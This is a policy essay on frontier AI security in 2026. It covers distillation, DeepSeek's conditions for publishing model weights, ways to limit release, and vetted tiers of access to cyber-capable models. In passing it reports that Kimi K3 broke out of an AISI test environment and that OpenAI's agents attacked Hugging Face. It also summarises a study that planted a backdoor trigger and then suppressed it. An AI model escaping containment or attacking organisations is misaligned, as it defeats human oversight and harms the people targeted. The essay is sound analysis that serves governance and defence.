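Even a developer that protects its weights perfectly still sends its model's answers to customers, and a competitor can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation. The resulting model is usually worse than the original, but training it costs the competitor far less than reaching the same level without those answers.

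Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had made 16 million unauthorised exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to AI Central. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could match. If each answer averaged 4 kilobytes, the answers would total 64 gigabytes. Even with outgoing data limited to 1 megabyte a second, the service could send them all in about 18 hours without triggering an alarm, because its purpose is to send answers to customers.

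Refusals give partial protection, because a student model can't copy an exploit that the teacher refused to write. But Anthropic said that Mythos's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without special training in security. A student that learns to program from harmless answers might therefore pick up some of the same skills. AI Central also notes that distilled models typically lose the original's safeguards.

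The White House responded in April 2026 with National Security and Technology Memorandum 4, from its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the memorandum identified "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models and directed federal agencies to work with companies on information sharing and countermeasures. This is a reasonable start, because the main difficulty is recognising that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts belong together, and a group that one company blocks can move to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share intelligence on distillation the same month through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By December, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the leading American developers had cracked down on the practice.

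It is unclear how much a crackdown on distillation can achieve. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely after American ones. The difference of about seven months is an upper limit on what stopping distillation could gain, because it also includes the benefits of copying methods others have already proved, buying similar training data more cheaply, reading published research, and spying, some of which would continue without distillation.

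### What security costs

Security slows research, and Anthropic's delay gives a rough idea of how much. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is between 12% and 23% of it. Suppose the delay shortens the American lead by the full six weeks and a theft would eliminate it. Considering only the effect on the lead, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a theft by more than 23 percentage points when the lead is six months, or 12 points when it is a year.

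That test is demanding, but it overstates the lost progress. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued during the delay. Anthropic will therefore lose less than six weeks of progress. The new clusters will also protect later models, and the test leaves out the harm that a thief could do with the model. The delay is harder to justify when Anthropic is compared with its American rivals, because they are often only a few months apart and a rival that skips the work can pull ahead. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

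Some smaller delays don't appear in any announcement. A researcher who needs a second person's approval to open a file has to wait for that person, and one who works on an isolated cluster can't simply download a useful tool. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, into safety and security projects, in addition to the dozens who had already moved.

The expense of security favours large companies. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, so it can pay for separate clusters and rewrite its suppliers' software. A start-up with 50 employees can't, and many of the costs don't shrink with the size of the company. A law that required level 4 of every developer would leave the market to a handful of firms. Basing the requirement on what a model can do would be fairer, because a small company whose model can't write a serious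 exploit has much less to protect. A small company with a dangerous model would still have to pay for the security or rent secure machines, because thieves would target it regardless of its size.

RAND concluded that level 5, the top of its security scale, was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company can hire good engineers, but it can't see what a foreign intelligence service is planning or investigate a recruit's contacts abroad as a government can. Designating AI companies as critical infrastructure is one way to provide this help, though a government could also offer it by contract. But officials who vet a company's staff and test its defences learn a great deal about its work and gain influence over whom it hires, and the company could lose some of its best researchers if the rules exclude foreign citizens. Vetting and hiring restrictions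 are easier to justify for the few people with access to the weights of the most dangerous models than for a company's whole staff.

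## Deciding whether a model's weights may be published

Protecting weights from theft does not restrict their distribution if the developer then publishes them. Several Chinese companies publish weights as a matter of strategy, and in 2026 some of them began to set conditions on doing so. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, whose open-weight reasoning model surprised the industry in January 2025, posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The summary explains how the company will decide whether to publish a model's weights.

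The policy's status is uncertain. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, and described its contents from copies users had saved. DeepSeek may therefore revise the procedure before applying it to a model.

DeepSeek still intends to publish weights. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company wrote that the question is rarely whether to release a model and more often through which channel and on what conditions. It did not name any model it plans to keep closed.

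### Testing what people will download

DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from hosted access through its website or API, and approval for hosted access doesn't authorise publication of the weights. Server-side filters don't come with the weights, so DeepSeek must run its safety tests without those filters on every model it wants to publish.

Test results can differ greatly depending on whether the server's filter is included. Suppose testers send a model 100 requests for help with an attack. The model complies with 40, and a filter on the server blocks 38 of those answers. A customer of the hosted service gets two harmful answers, while someone who downloads the weights gets 40.

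The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the company's example that a model able to deceive may have no tendency to do so. This distinction between ability and tendency matters most for loss of control. A low tendency to assist with cyberattacks is little reassurance, because a criminal who has the weights can retrain the model to comply.

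For a realistic test, a developer should therefore switch off the filters and also test a copy of the model that it has retrained to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker would. The detailed accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe tests without filters but none after this kind of retraining.

### The three levels

For each risk area, DeepSeek then compares the model with others and places it in one of three levels (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). A model with a modest overall ranking can therefore still reach the top level for cyberattacks.

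| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without server-side filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
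| L3 | At or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety; approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it will not accept, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework sets five red lines across the four risk areas. Each one combines the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability the model would give that source. DeepSeek acknowledges that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

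According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It could also offer the model only through its own servers, if the model passes the separate assessment for that channel.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. All regular members therefore work for the company, and some run the products that a popular release would promote. 刘 notes that nobody yet knows how strictly companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

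DeepSeek has commissioned one outside assessment, from Concordia AI, of its V4-Pro model. 程 reports that Concordia AI published the result on 25 November. Concordia AI knows the subject well, but it helped write the red lines and was working for DeepSeek, so a second assessor with neither connection would be useful.

### Taking one model through the procedure

In a hypothetical example, DeepSeek tests a model, M, on 100 hacking tasks with the filters off. The strongest open-weight model solves 60 of them and the best closed model solves 85. If M solves 55, it is at L1 and DeepSeek can publish it after the ordinary assessment. If M solves 70, it is at L2, and the company must compare it with the red lines, apply its safeguards and ask the committee for approval. It must do this even if M is at L1 in the other three risk areas.

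Now suppose M solves 88, which puts it at L3. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the remaining risk is far enough below the red line. Exame describes the margin of safety as the distance between the risk that remains after safeguards and the limit the company considers unacceptable. In symbols,

margin = red line − remaining risk

The accounts of the policy give no unit for either quantity and no minimum size for the margin. Suppose, for example, that the red line is a 50% chance that an ordinary criminal could use M to break into a hospital network with standard defences. Testers playing the criminal succeed in 2 of 20 simulated attempts, or 10%, so the margin seems to be 40 percentage points. But with so few attempts, the exact 95% interval for the success rate extends up to 32%, so a cautious company would count a margin of only 18 points. If the testers then retrain M to stop refusing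 and succeed in 8 of 20 attempts, the interval extends up to 64%, which is above the red line, so a cautious company would count no margin.

DeepSeek would record the margin internally. It promises that each release will come with a model card that summarizes the test results and gives the reasons for the decision. That is more than many developers provide, but readers could check the company's reasoning only if the card also included the red line and the uncertainty in the estimate.

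### How relative thresholds drift

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models as well as its own. Let c be the score of the model it wants to publish, o the score of the strongest open-weight model and f the score of the best closed model. Then the model is at

- L1 if c < o
- L2 if o ≤ c < f
- L3 if c ≥ f

Nobody can recall published weights, so o doesn't fall, while f rises as companies improve their closed models. A model with a fixed score can therefore only move down.

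| Month | Event | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Level of a model that scores 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | DeepSeek finishes the model | 60 | 85 | L3 |
| 3 | A US company releases a stronger closed model | 60 | 95 | L2 |
| 6 | Another developer publishes weights that score 90 | 90 | 95 | L1 |

The model can do as much damage in month six as in month zero, but DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to publish it. One careless developer can lower the level for everyone who follows the policy. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, a new frontier ability will usually fall to L1 in about that time.

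Publication also helps other developers catch up. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese developers first built their models on Llama, which the US company Meta had published with open weights. A strong release can therefore raise o twice, once when it appears and again when others improve on it.

Relative levels have a reasonable justification. If criminals can already download a model that scores 90, they gain little from one that scores 88, and withholding the weaker model would deprive honest users of it for almost no benefit. Under this marginal-risk test, though, small increases in risk can still add up. DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, but the red lines, the only fixed limits in the procedure, apply only from L2 upwards. Once another developer has published a model beyond a red line, DeepSeek can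 publish anything slightly weaker without checking it against that line. Extending the red-line analysis to L1 would close this gap but add work on models that are mostly harmless.

The reference scores are also hard to measure. On Vals AI's CyberBench, GPT-6 Astra scored below the open-weight Kimi K3, probably because it refused many of the tasks. Taken at face value, these scores would place the closed frontier below the best open-weight model, and a new model that scored between the two would belong to both L1 and L3. DeepSeek can't switch off a US company's safeguards to correct for this, and Anthropic bars Chinese firms from using its models.

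Chance can also put a model at the wrong level. Suppose M can solve 65% of a certain kind of task and the strongest open-weight model can solve 60%, so M belongs at L2. On a test of 100 tasks with independent results, M would score lower than the other model about 21% of the time and be placed at L1. A careful developer would assign the higher level whenever the two scores were too close to show which model was better.

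Relative thresholds work better for security against theft, because a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one he can download. A company framework from August 2025 in METR's collection requires protection for unreleased weights only when a model is at least as capable as an open-weight model already on the market.

### What other Chinese developers did in 2026

In November, Alibaba launched its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, only as a hosted service and withheld its 2.4 trillion weights, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba had published the weights of earlier flagships, and its Qwen models have been among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that Alibaba trained the model to keep knowledge that helps people find and repair software flaws,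 and left out material meant to improve attacks.

Alibaba also said its internal tests had found no evidence that Qwen4-Max would substantially improve users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. If so, danger does not fully explain why the company kept the weights closed. Alibaba earns money when customers use the model on its cloud, and would have to compete with other hosts if it published the weights, so both safety and revenue may have influenced the decision. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight* reported that Alibaba still planned smaller open-weight versions, and by 4 December the company had released one, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

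Tencent limited the cyber training of its Hy4 model to defence. Moonshot AI said in October that it had deliberately weakened the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment run by AISI, though Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

Z.ai left GLM-5.3's abilities intact and tried to prepare defenders for them. Before publishing the weights in August, it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. The warnings help the organisations that receive and act on them, but anyone who downloads the model can use it to look for flaws that Z.ai missed.

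Ding and Anderson connect the changes to a Chinese proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. But it is hard to tell what the government wants. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and control" in the same speech in July. Developers may be reducing their models' offensive abilities partly so that they can keep publishing the weights.

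Outsiders can't easily evaluate these measures. An October analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Reports of the changes at Tencent and Moonshot don't include scores from before and after, so it's unclear how much ability the companies removed.

### Alternatives to withholding the weights

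Developers have options between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiered release, and for investing in technical safeguards and in preparing society for more capable models. The main options differ in how long they remain effective once someone has the weights.

**Delaying publication** gives defenders time to repair flaws, and a developer can let vetted defenders use the model in the meantime. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which was long enough to run tests and send warnings but too short for most repairs. Even if defenders fixed half of the remaining known flaws every three months, they would fix only about 10% in two weeks.

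A long delay works only while no one else publishes an equally capable model. Suppose rivals are equally likely to do so in any month, and on average it takes them m months. If the developer waits d months, the average time for which its delay keeps the ability out of public hands is

m × (1 − e^(−d/m))

If m is five months, a six-month delay gives about 3.5 months of protection on average. A longer delay can't raise the average above five months, but the developer's customers go without the weights throughout.

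**Filtering the training data** lasts longer, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just undo a refusal. Filtering should work best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, such as the steps for growing a particular pathogen. Alibaba and Tencent are trying it on hacking, which is a harder case because programmers and attackers need much the same knowledge.

Filtering could still remove detailed knowledge of how to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit. But a user can put an exploitation guide in the prompt, and a model that programs well may be able to follow it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no current method eliminates the risk.

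**Resistance to retraining** means building a model so that its safeguards survive further training. Existing methods are weak, and some companies openly alter published models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes how the company Interpretic AI removed political censorship from Qwen3.8-27B and put the result on Hugging Face in October. Censorship differs from a cyber safeguard, but both limit a model's behaviour, and Alibaba can't enforce either after publication.

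Resistance to retraining that removes safeguards would help most if the retraining cost more than any attacker would pay. A high but payable cost would help less, because one group can retrain the model and share it. If removing the safeguards costs $100,000 and 10,000 people download the altered model, that is $10 per person. A developer should therefore measure resistance against a well-funded team that intends to publish, even if most users could never afford the retraining.

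**Publishing a smaller relative** of the model lets outsiders study something similar without getting the original's full abilities. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law requiring frontier developers to publish a small "analog" model within one to three months of each major release. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the original, use the same training data and learn from the original's outputs. Alibaba's practice already looks somewhat similar. Its Qwen4-35B-A3B has about 1.5% as many weights as Qwen4-Max and came out less than three weeks after it.

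The idea depends on whether safety research on a small model also applies to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with steering vectors, sets of numbers that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal signals. Researchers planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion weights and found a vector that suppressed it. After they translated the vector for two other models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. The computing time cost less than $80.

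This is encouraging, but Qwen4-Max is 800 times as large as the larger of those two models. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog would cost $92,759, but that is for one with 8 billion weights, and by their own minimum an analog of Qwen4-Max would need at least 12 billion. The price would still be small for a frontier developer. A more serious concern is that attackers can also study the analog, and jailbreaks they develop on it might work on the original. The proposal therefore requires a security evaluation before release.

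### The case for publishing

All of these alternatives give up something that full publication provides, and the loss can be considerable.

Independent research is one example. A researcher with the weights can examine how the model works inside, repeat a test on exactly the same version, and continue after the developer has replaced it. The company Hirundo reported in October that the security of code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed with the client named in the developer's instructions. Someone with hosted access might have noticed the pattern, but Hirundo could also release a modified version of the model. (Nobody outside the company had replicated its measurements by 1 November, and Hirundo publishes modified models, so it has an interest in finding faults.)

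Privacy gives organisations with sensitive records a strong reason to want published weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines never sends patient data to a supplier. The business magazine Inc. Russia wrote that if DeepSeek kept its best models closed, companies that must keep data in-house could turn to open-weight models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Alibaba's best model is already closed, however, which narrows that choice. Confidential computing may eventually let customers use hosted models without exposing their data, but they would still depend on the supplier to keep offering the service.

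Open weights can also save money. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. The software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Part of the saving comes from these models being cheap to run, and a closed model could be just as cheap. But when anyone may host a model, its developer can't raise the price much without losing customers to another host.

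In July 2026, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Palantir, Replit and other technology companies made this argument in an open letter. They called on the United States to build "a strong, open ecosystem", and wrote that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Several signatories would profit from such an ecosystem, because they buy models, publish them or rent out the machines that run them. But the argument about competition doesn't depend on their motives. If three companies control every capable model, each can decide what millions of other businesses pay and what they may build.

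Countries have a similar interest in open weights. A government that relies on a hosted foreign model can lose access through a trade dispute or a change in the supplier's terms, as Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese firms shows, but it can keep using weights it has downloaded. Chinese open-weight models, which Stanford HAI describes as "unavoidable" in the global market, give countries without frontier developers an alternative to US suppliers. These countries still depend on foreign companies for the next version, however, and may inherit their censorship. Some governments also distrust the source. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order in October restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

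People disagree about whether openness makes models themselves more secure. Guillaume Princen, who leads Anthropic's international business, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. His point applies less well to weights than to ordinary software, where it is well established, because nobody can read and correct 753 billion numbers the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, and a corrected model reaches only the users who install it. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own research in *Nature* found open models particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks.

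The best-known defensive use of open weights is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July 2026. Axios attributed the choice to refusals by hosted US models. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. On either account, a downloadable model met a defender's legitimate need during an attack when closed suppliers didn't.

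A fast vetted-access programme for defenders could have met the same need. But an organisation would have to join before an attack, and many small ones won't know they need to. An open-weight model is available to all of them at once, as well as to volunteers who maintain software libraries. It is also available to criminals, who have already used DeepSeek's model in attacks.

How strong a public model needs to be depends on the benefit sought. Revolut's engineers can write code with a model six months behind the frontier, and a hospital can summarise records with an even older one. Defenders have the strongest case for using the newest models, because an attacker may be using one. But GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face chose, trailed the best closed models by several months. Its use in July is good evidence for keeping capable open-weight models available, but weaker evidence for publishing a model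 that has just reached the frontier.

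## Deciding who may use a restricted model

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to decide who may use the model through its servers. For their strongest cyber models, Anthropic and OpenAI now check who an applicant is and what work they do, and loosen the model's safeguards only for those who pass.

### From a partner list to access tiers

Anthropic first limited access to Mythos Preview to a list of organisations. On 7 April 2026 it opened Project Glasswing to eleven named companies and foundations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June it announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries,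 which improved coverage of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes an identity-based programme in which defenders applied for access and, once approved, met fewer refusals from GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group responsible for critical infrastructure.

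The two programmes have since become more alike. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had loosened safeguards only on less capable models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Glasswing members moved to the highest of three new tiers without another review for the models they already used. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers.

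| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of security work, background checks and company-controlled devices |
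| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank networks | Organisations, up to 25 users | The above, plus a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, identity verification and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification |

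Anthropic gives all three tiers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, but varies the work each tier may do with them. OpenAI also varies the models by tier. Daybreak Blue users get GPT-6 Astra only with its ordinary safeguards, and a Red organisation needs further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A hospital's security team in the lowest tier can therefore use a Mythos model with some safeguards loosened, but cannot do the same with either of those OpenAI models.

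### Checking identity and purpose

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what an applicant must provide. An individual needs a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, such as a public register, and usually won't accept a screenshot.

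Purpose is harder to check than identity. Applicants describe their work, and those that are in-house or government red teams also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic often can't tell from a request whether the server belongs to the user. It also relies on applicants' own statements about many of their security controls. A dishonest employee at a legitimate firm could pass every check.

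Repeat attempts also matter, because Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days. Suppose a criminal posing as a legitimate applicant has a 5% chance of approval each time, and the attempts are independent. After a year of weekly applications, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. The true figure would be much lower if reviewers remembered past applicants and the criminal couldn't keep applying under new identities. Checking identity documents and business registers therefore does more to stop repeat attempts than reading a written description of the applicant's work.

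### Allowed uses, logs and disclosure

Anthropic prohibits some uses even in its highest tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and mass destruction of data. Approval normally covers only the organisation's own systems and independent research. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval for each service it offers. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell their access or build it into products for customers.

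To enforce these rules, Anthropic keeps records of what users do and has people review the requests that automatic filters flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention and can join without it. The records also create a risk, because a log of a bank's unfixed security flaws would be very useful to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

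A partner that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it before telling anyone, but it has to report flaws in other people's software to the maintainers first. Anthropic has promised to publish details of the flaws it finds only after a fix is in place, which can take a while. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scans of open-source projects had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws by June. Independent reviewers had checked 1,752 findings rated serious and confirmed over 90% of them. If the rest are about as accurate, volunteer maintainers could receive several hundred false alarms unless someone screens the reports first.

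### One model in two versions

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. When a Fable 5 user asks for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's filters pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company had set the filters conservatively, so they would also divert some legitimate security work. OpenAI, by contrast, had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

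With two versions, programmers and scientists can use a model's general abilities without waiting for the company to vet them. The company can also adjust the filters for each group. Anthropic measured the effect with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model plans and carries out a multi-stage attack. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. According to Help Net Security, the filters stopped all 50 attempts from an ordinary account at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and 34 succeeded.

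An attacker would therefore gain far more from a Red Team account than from a Defense one, which justifies the stricter checks. The test doesn't measure how often the filters interfere with honest defensive work. To measure that, Anthropic would need to run a similar test on tasks such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in.

The weakness of this design is that the public version still has the dangerous ability. Anyone who gets past Fable 5's filters has, for that request, something close to Mythos 5 without an identity check, so vetting Mythos users carefully achieves little if Fable's filters are poor. In June, a disagreement over a possible jailbreak contributed to the US order that made Anthropic suspend both models.

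Anthropic has also begun to sell the model's results without giving customers access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model for an exploit. This is safer than direct access, though a list of flaws can also help an attacker. Claude Security is for code the customer owns, but a criminal with a business account could copy an open-source library into a private folder and try to have it scanned.

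### Leaks and errors

Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group on a private Discord channel who guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that an earlier leak from the start-up Mercor had given them an idea of where to look. The group was still using the model about two weeks after the launch, reportedly not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

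Vetting would not have kept these people out, because they never applied. The failure was in a contractor's system, so a developer has to protect every route to the model, not just the official one. The damage was at least reversible, since Anthropic could still shut them out. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights.

OpenAI disclosed a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue access from the people affected and asked them to apply again. It apologised but did not say whether the fault had given access to anyone who should have failed the checks.

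The risk grows with the number of users. If 200 Glasswing members each filled their 25 places in the top tier, 5,000 people would have access to Anthropic's least restricted models. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking or misusing a login, the chance of at least one case in a year would be about 39%. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need advanced cyber tools. At that scale some attackers will get in, so the company's monitoring of users will matter more than its screening of applicants.

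### Who got access

ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that Anthropic did not name the members it added in June or their countries, so it is hard to say which hospitals or water utilities got access to Mythos. However, 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO had joined, and Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* named SK Hynix, SK Telecom, the login company Okta and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

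Anthropic's own measure, the number of people a major attack could affect, is more informative. The company estimated that number at more than 100 million for most of the new partners. No American water utility serves that many people, but a company that makes control software for thousands of utilities might. Choosing suppliers first is sensible while few places are available, because one fix reaches all of a supplier's customers, but it doesn't address a small utility's own security lapses, such as a password it never changed.

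Since October, smaller organisations have had a better chance of getting access. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure and aims to answer applications in two days. Running a water plant doesn't by itself qualify an operator for the top tier, which is reasonable because few water plant operators need to rehearse attacks on a power grid.

Open-source maintainers can apply as individuals if they have a paid plan, and both companies offer some of them free credits. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers find and fix flaws. But individuals can't get Red Team Access or apply for Daybreak Red, so a volunteer who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters may have to find a company to build it.

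Allied governments have found their access least secure. 新智元's *Anthropic走出危机？* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that ENISA received an invitation to Glasswing before the June order but then learned that it would not get access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American companies, the security company Dragos and the network supplier Cisco, could keep using Mythos Preview. ENISA, which helps protect 27 friendly countries, therefore had less access than some private companies, although nobody has suggested that it was likely to misuse the model.

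The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons for refusing an organisation, including the laws where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and a business that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are fair concerns about an intelligence contractor in a hostile state, but applying them to a whole country would also exclude its hospitals.

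### Private selection and the White House

The best arguments for letting developers choose the users are speed and knowledge. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, and a government programme would have had trouble moving that fast. The developer also knows what its model can do, runs the filters and can cut off a user within minutes. If the head start lasts only a few months, a fair but slow selection process could use up much of it.

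The developer also has a financial interest in who gets access. Axios described selective access as a way for companies to keep hacking tools from criminals while still earning money from the tools, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for places. Several of the first partners had business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell its models through their clouds, and SK Telecom invested $100 million in it in 2023. This doesn't show that anyone bought a place, and the importance of Amazon's and Microsoft's software would justify including them anyway. But CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, also had access, and their rivals had to compete with them without Mythos.

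RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, accepts that access tiers can be useful but objects to how companies run them. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. Anthropic has since published many of its criteria, at least for its two lower tiers. It has done less about appeals. Refused applicants may reapply, but the programme guide describes no independent review. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

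RUSI also warns that access has become a matter of American national security, which leaves other countries dependent on decisions they can't see. They may turn to Chinese open-weight models, as Singapore did when it built part of its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen. The restriction would then cover fewer of the world's users.

The White House's role makes it harder to say who is responsible. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays this report and the White House's reply that participation was voluntary. Anthropic says it reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, which confirms part of the report. Officials had also contacted Anthropic about SK Telecom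 before the June order, according to 新智元.

Officials may know about an applicant's ties to foreign spies when the company doesn't, so their advice is useful. But when the company and the government decide together, each can say the other was responsible if an applicant complains. RUSI adds that a company negotiating alone has little power to refuse the government, and that a standard shared by all the developers would strengthen its position.

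### Access as an essential service

A government could regulate vetted access like electricity, as a service that people need and a few companies control. Suppliers of such services usually have to publish their terms, treat similar customers alike and keep the supply going. Each duty would need some adjustment for AI, because AI companies have more reason than electricity companies to worry that a customer will use the service to attack others.

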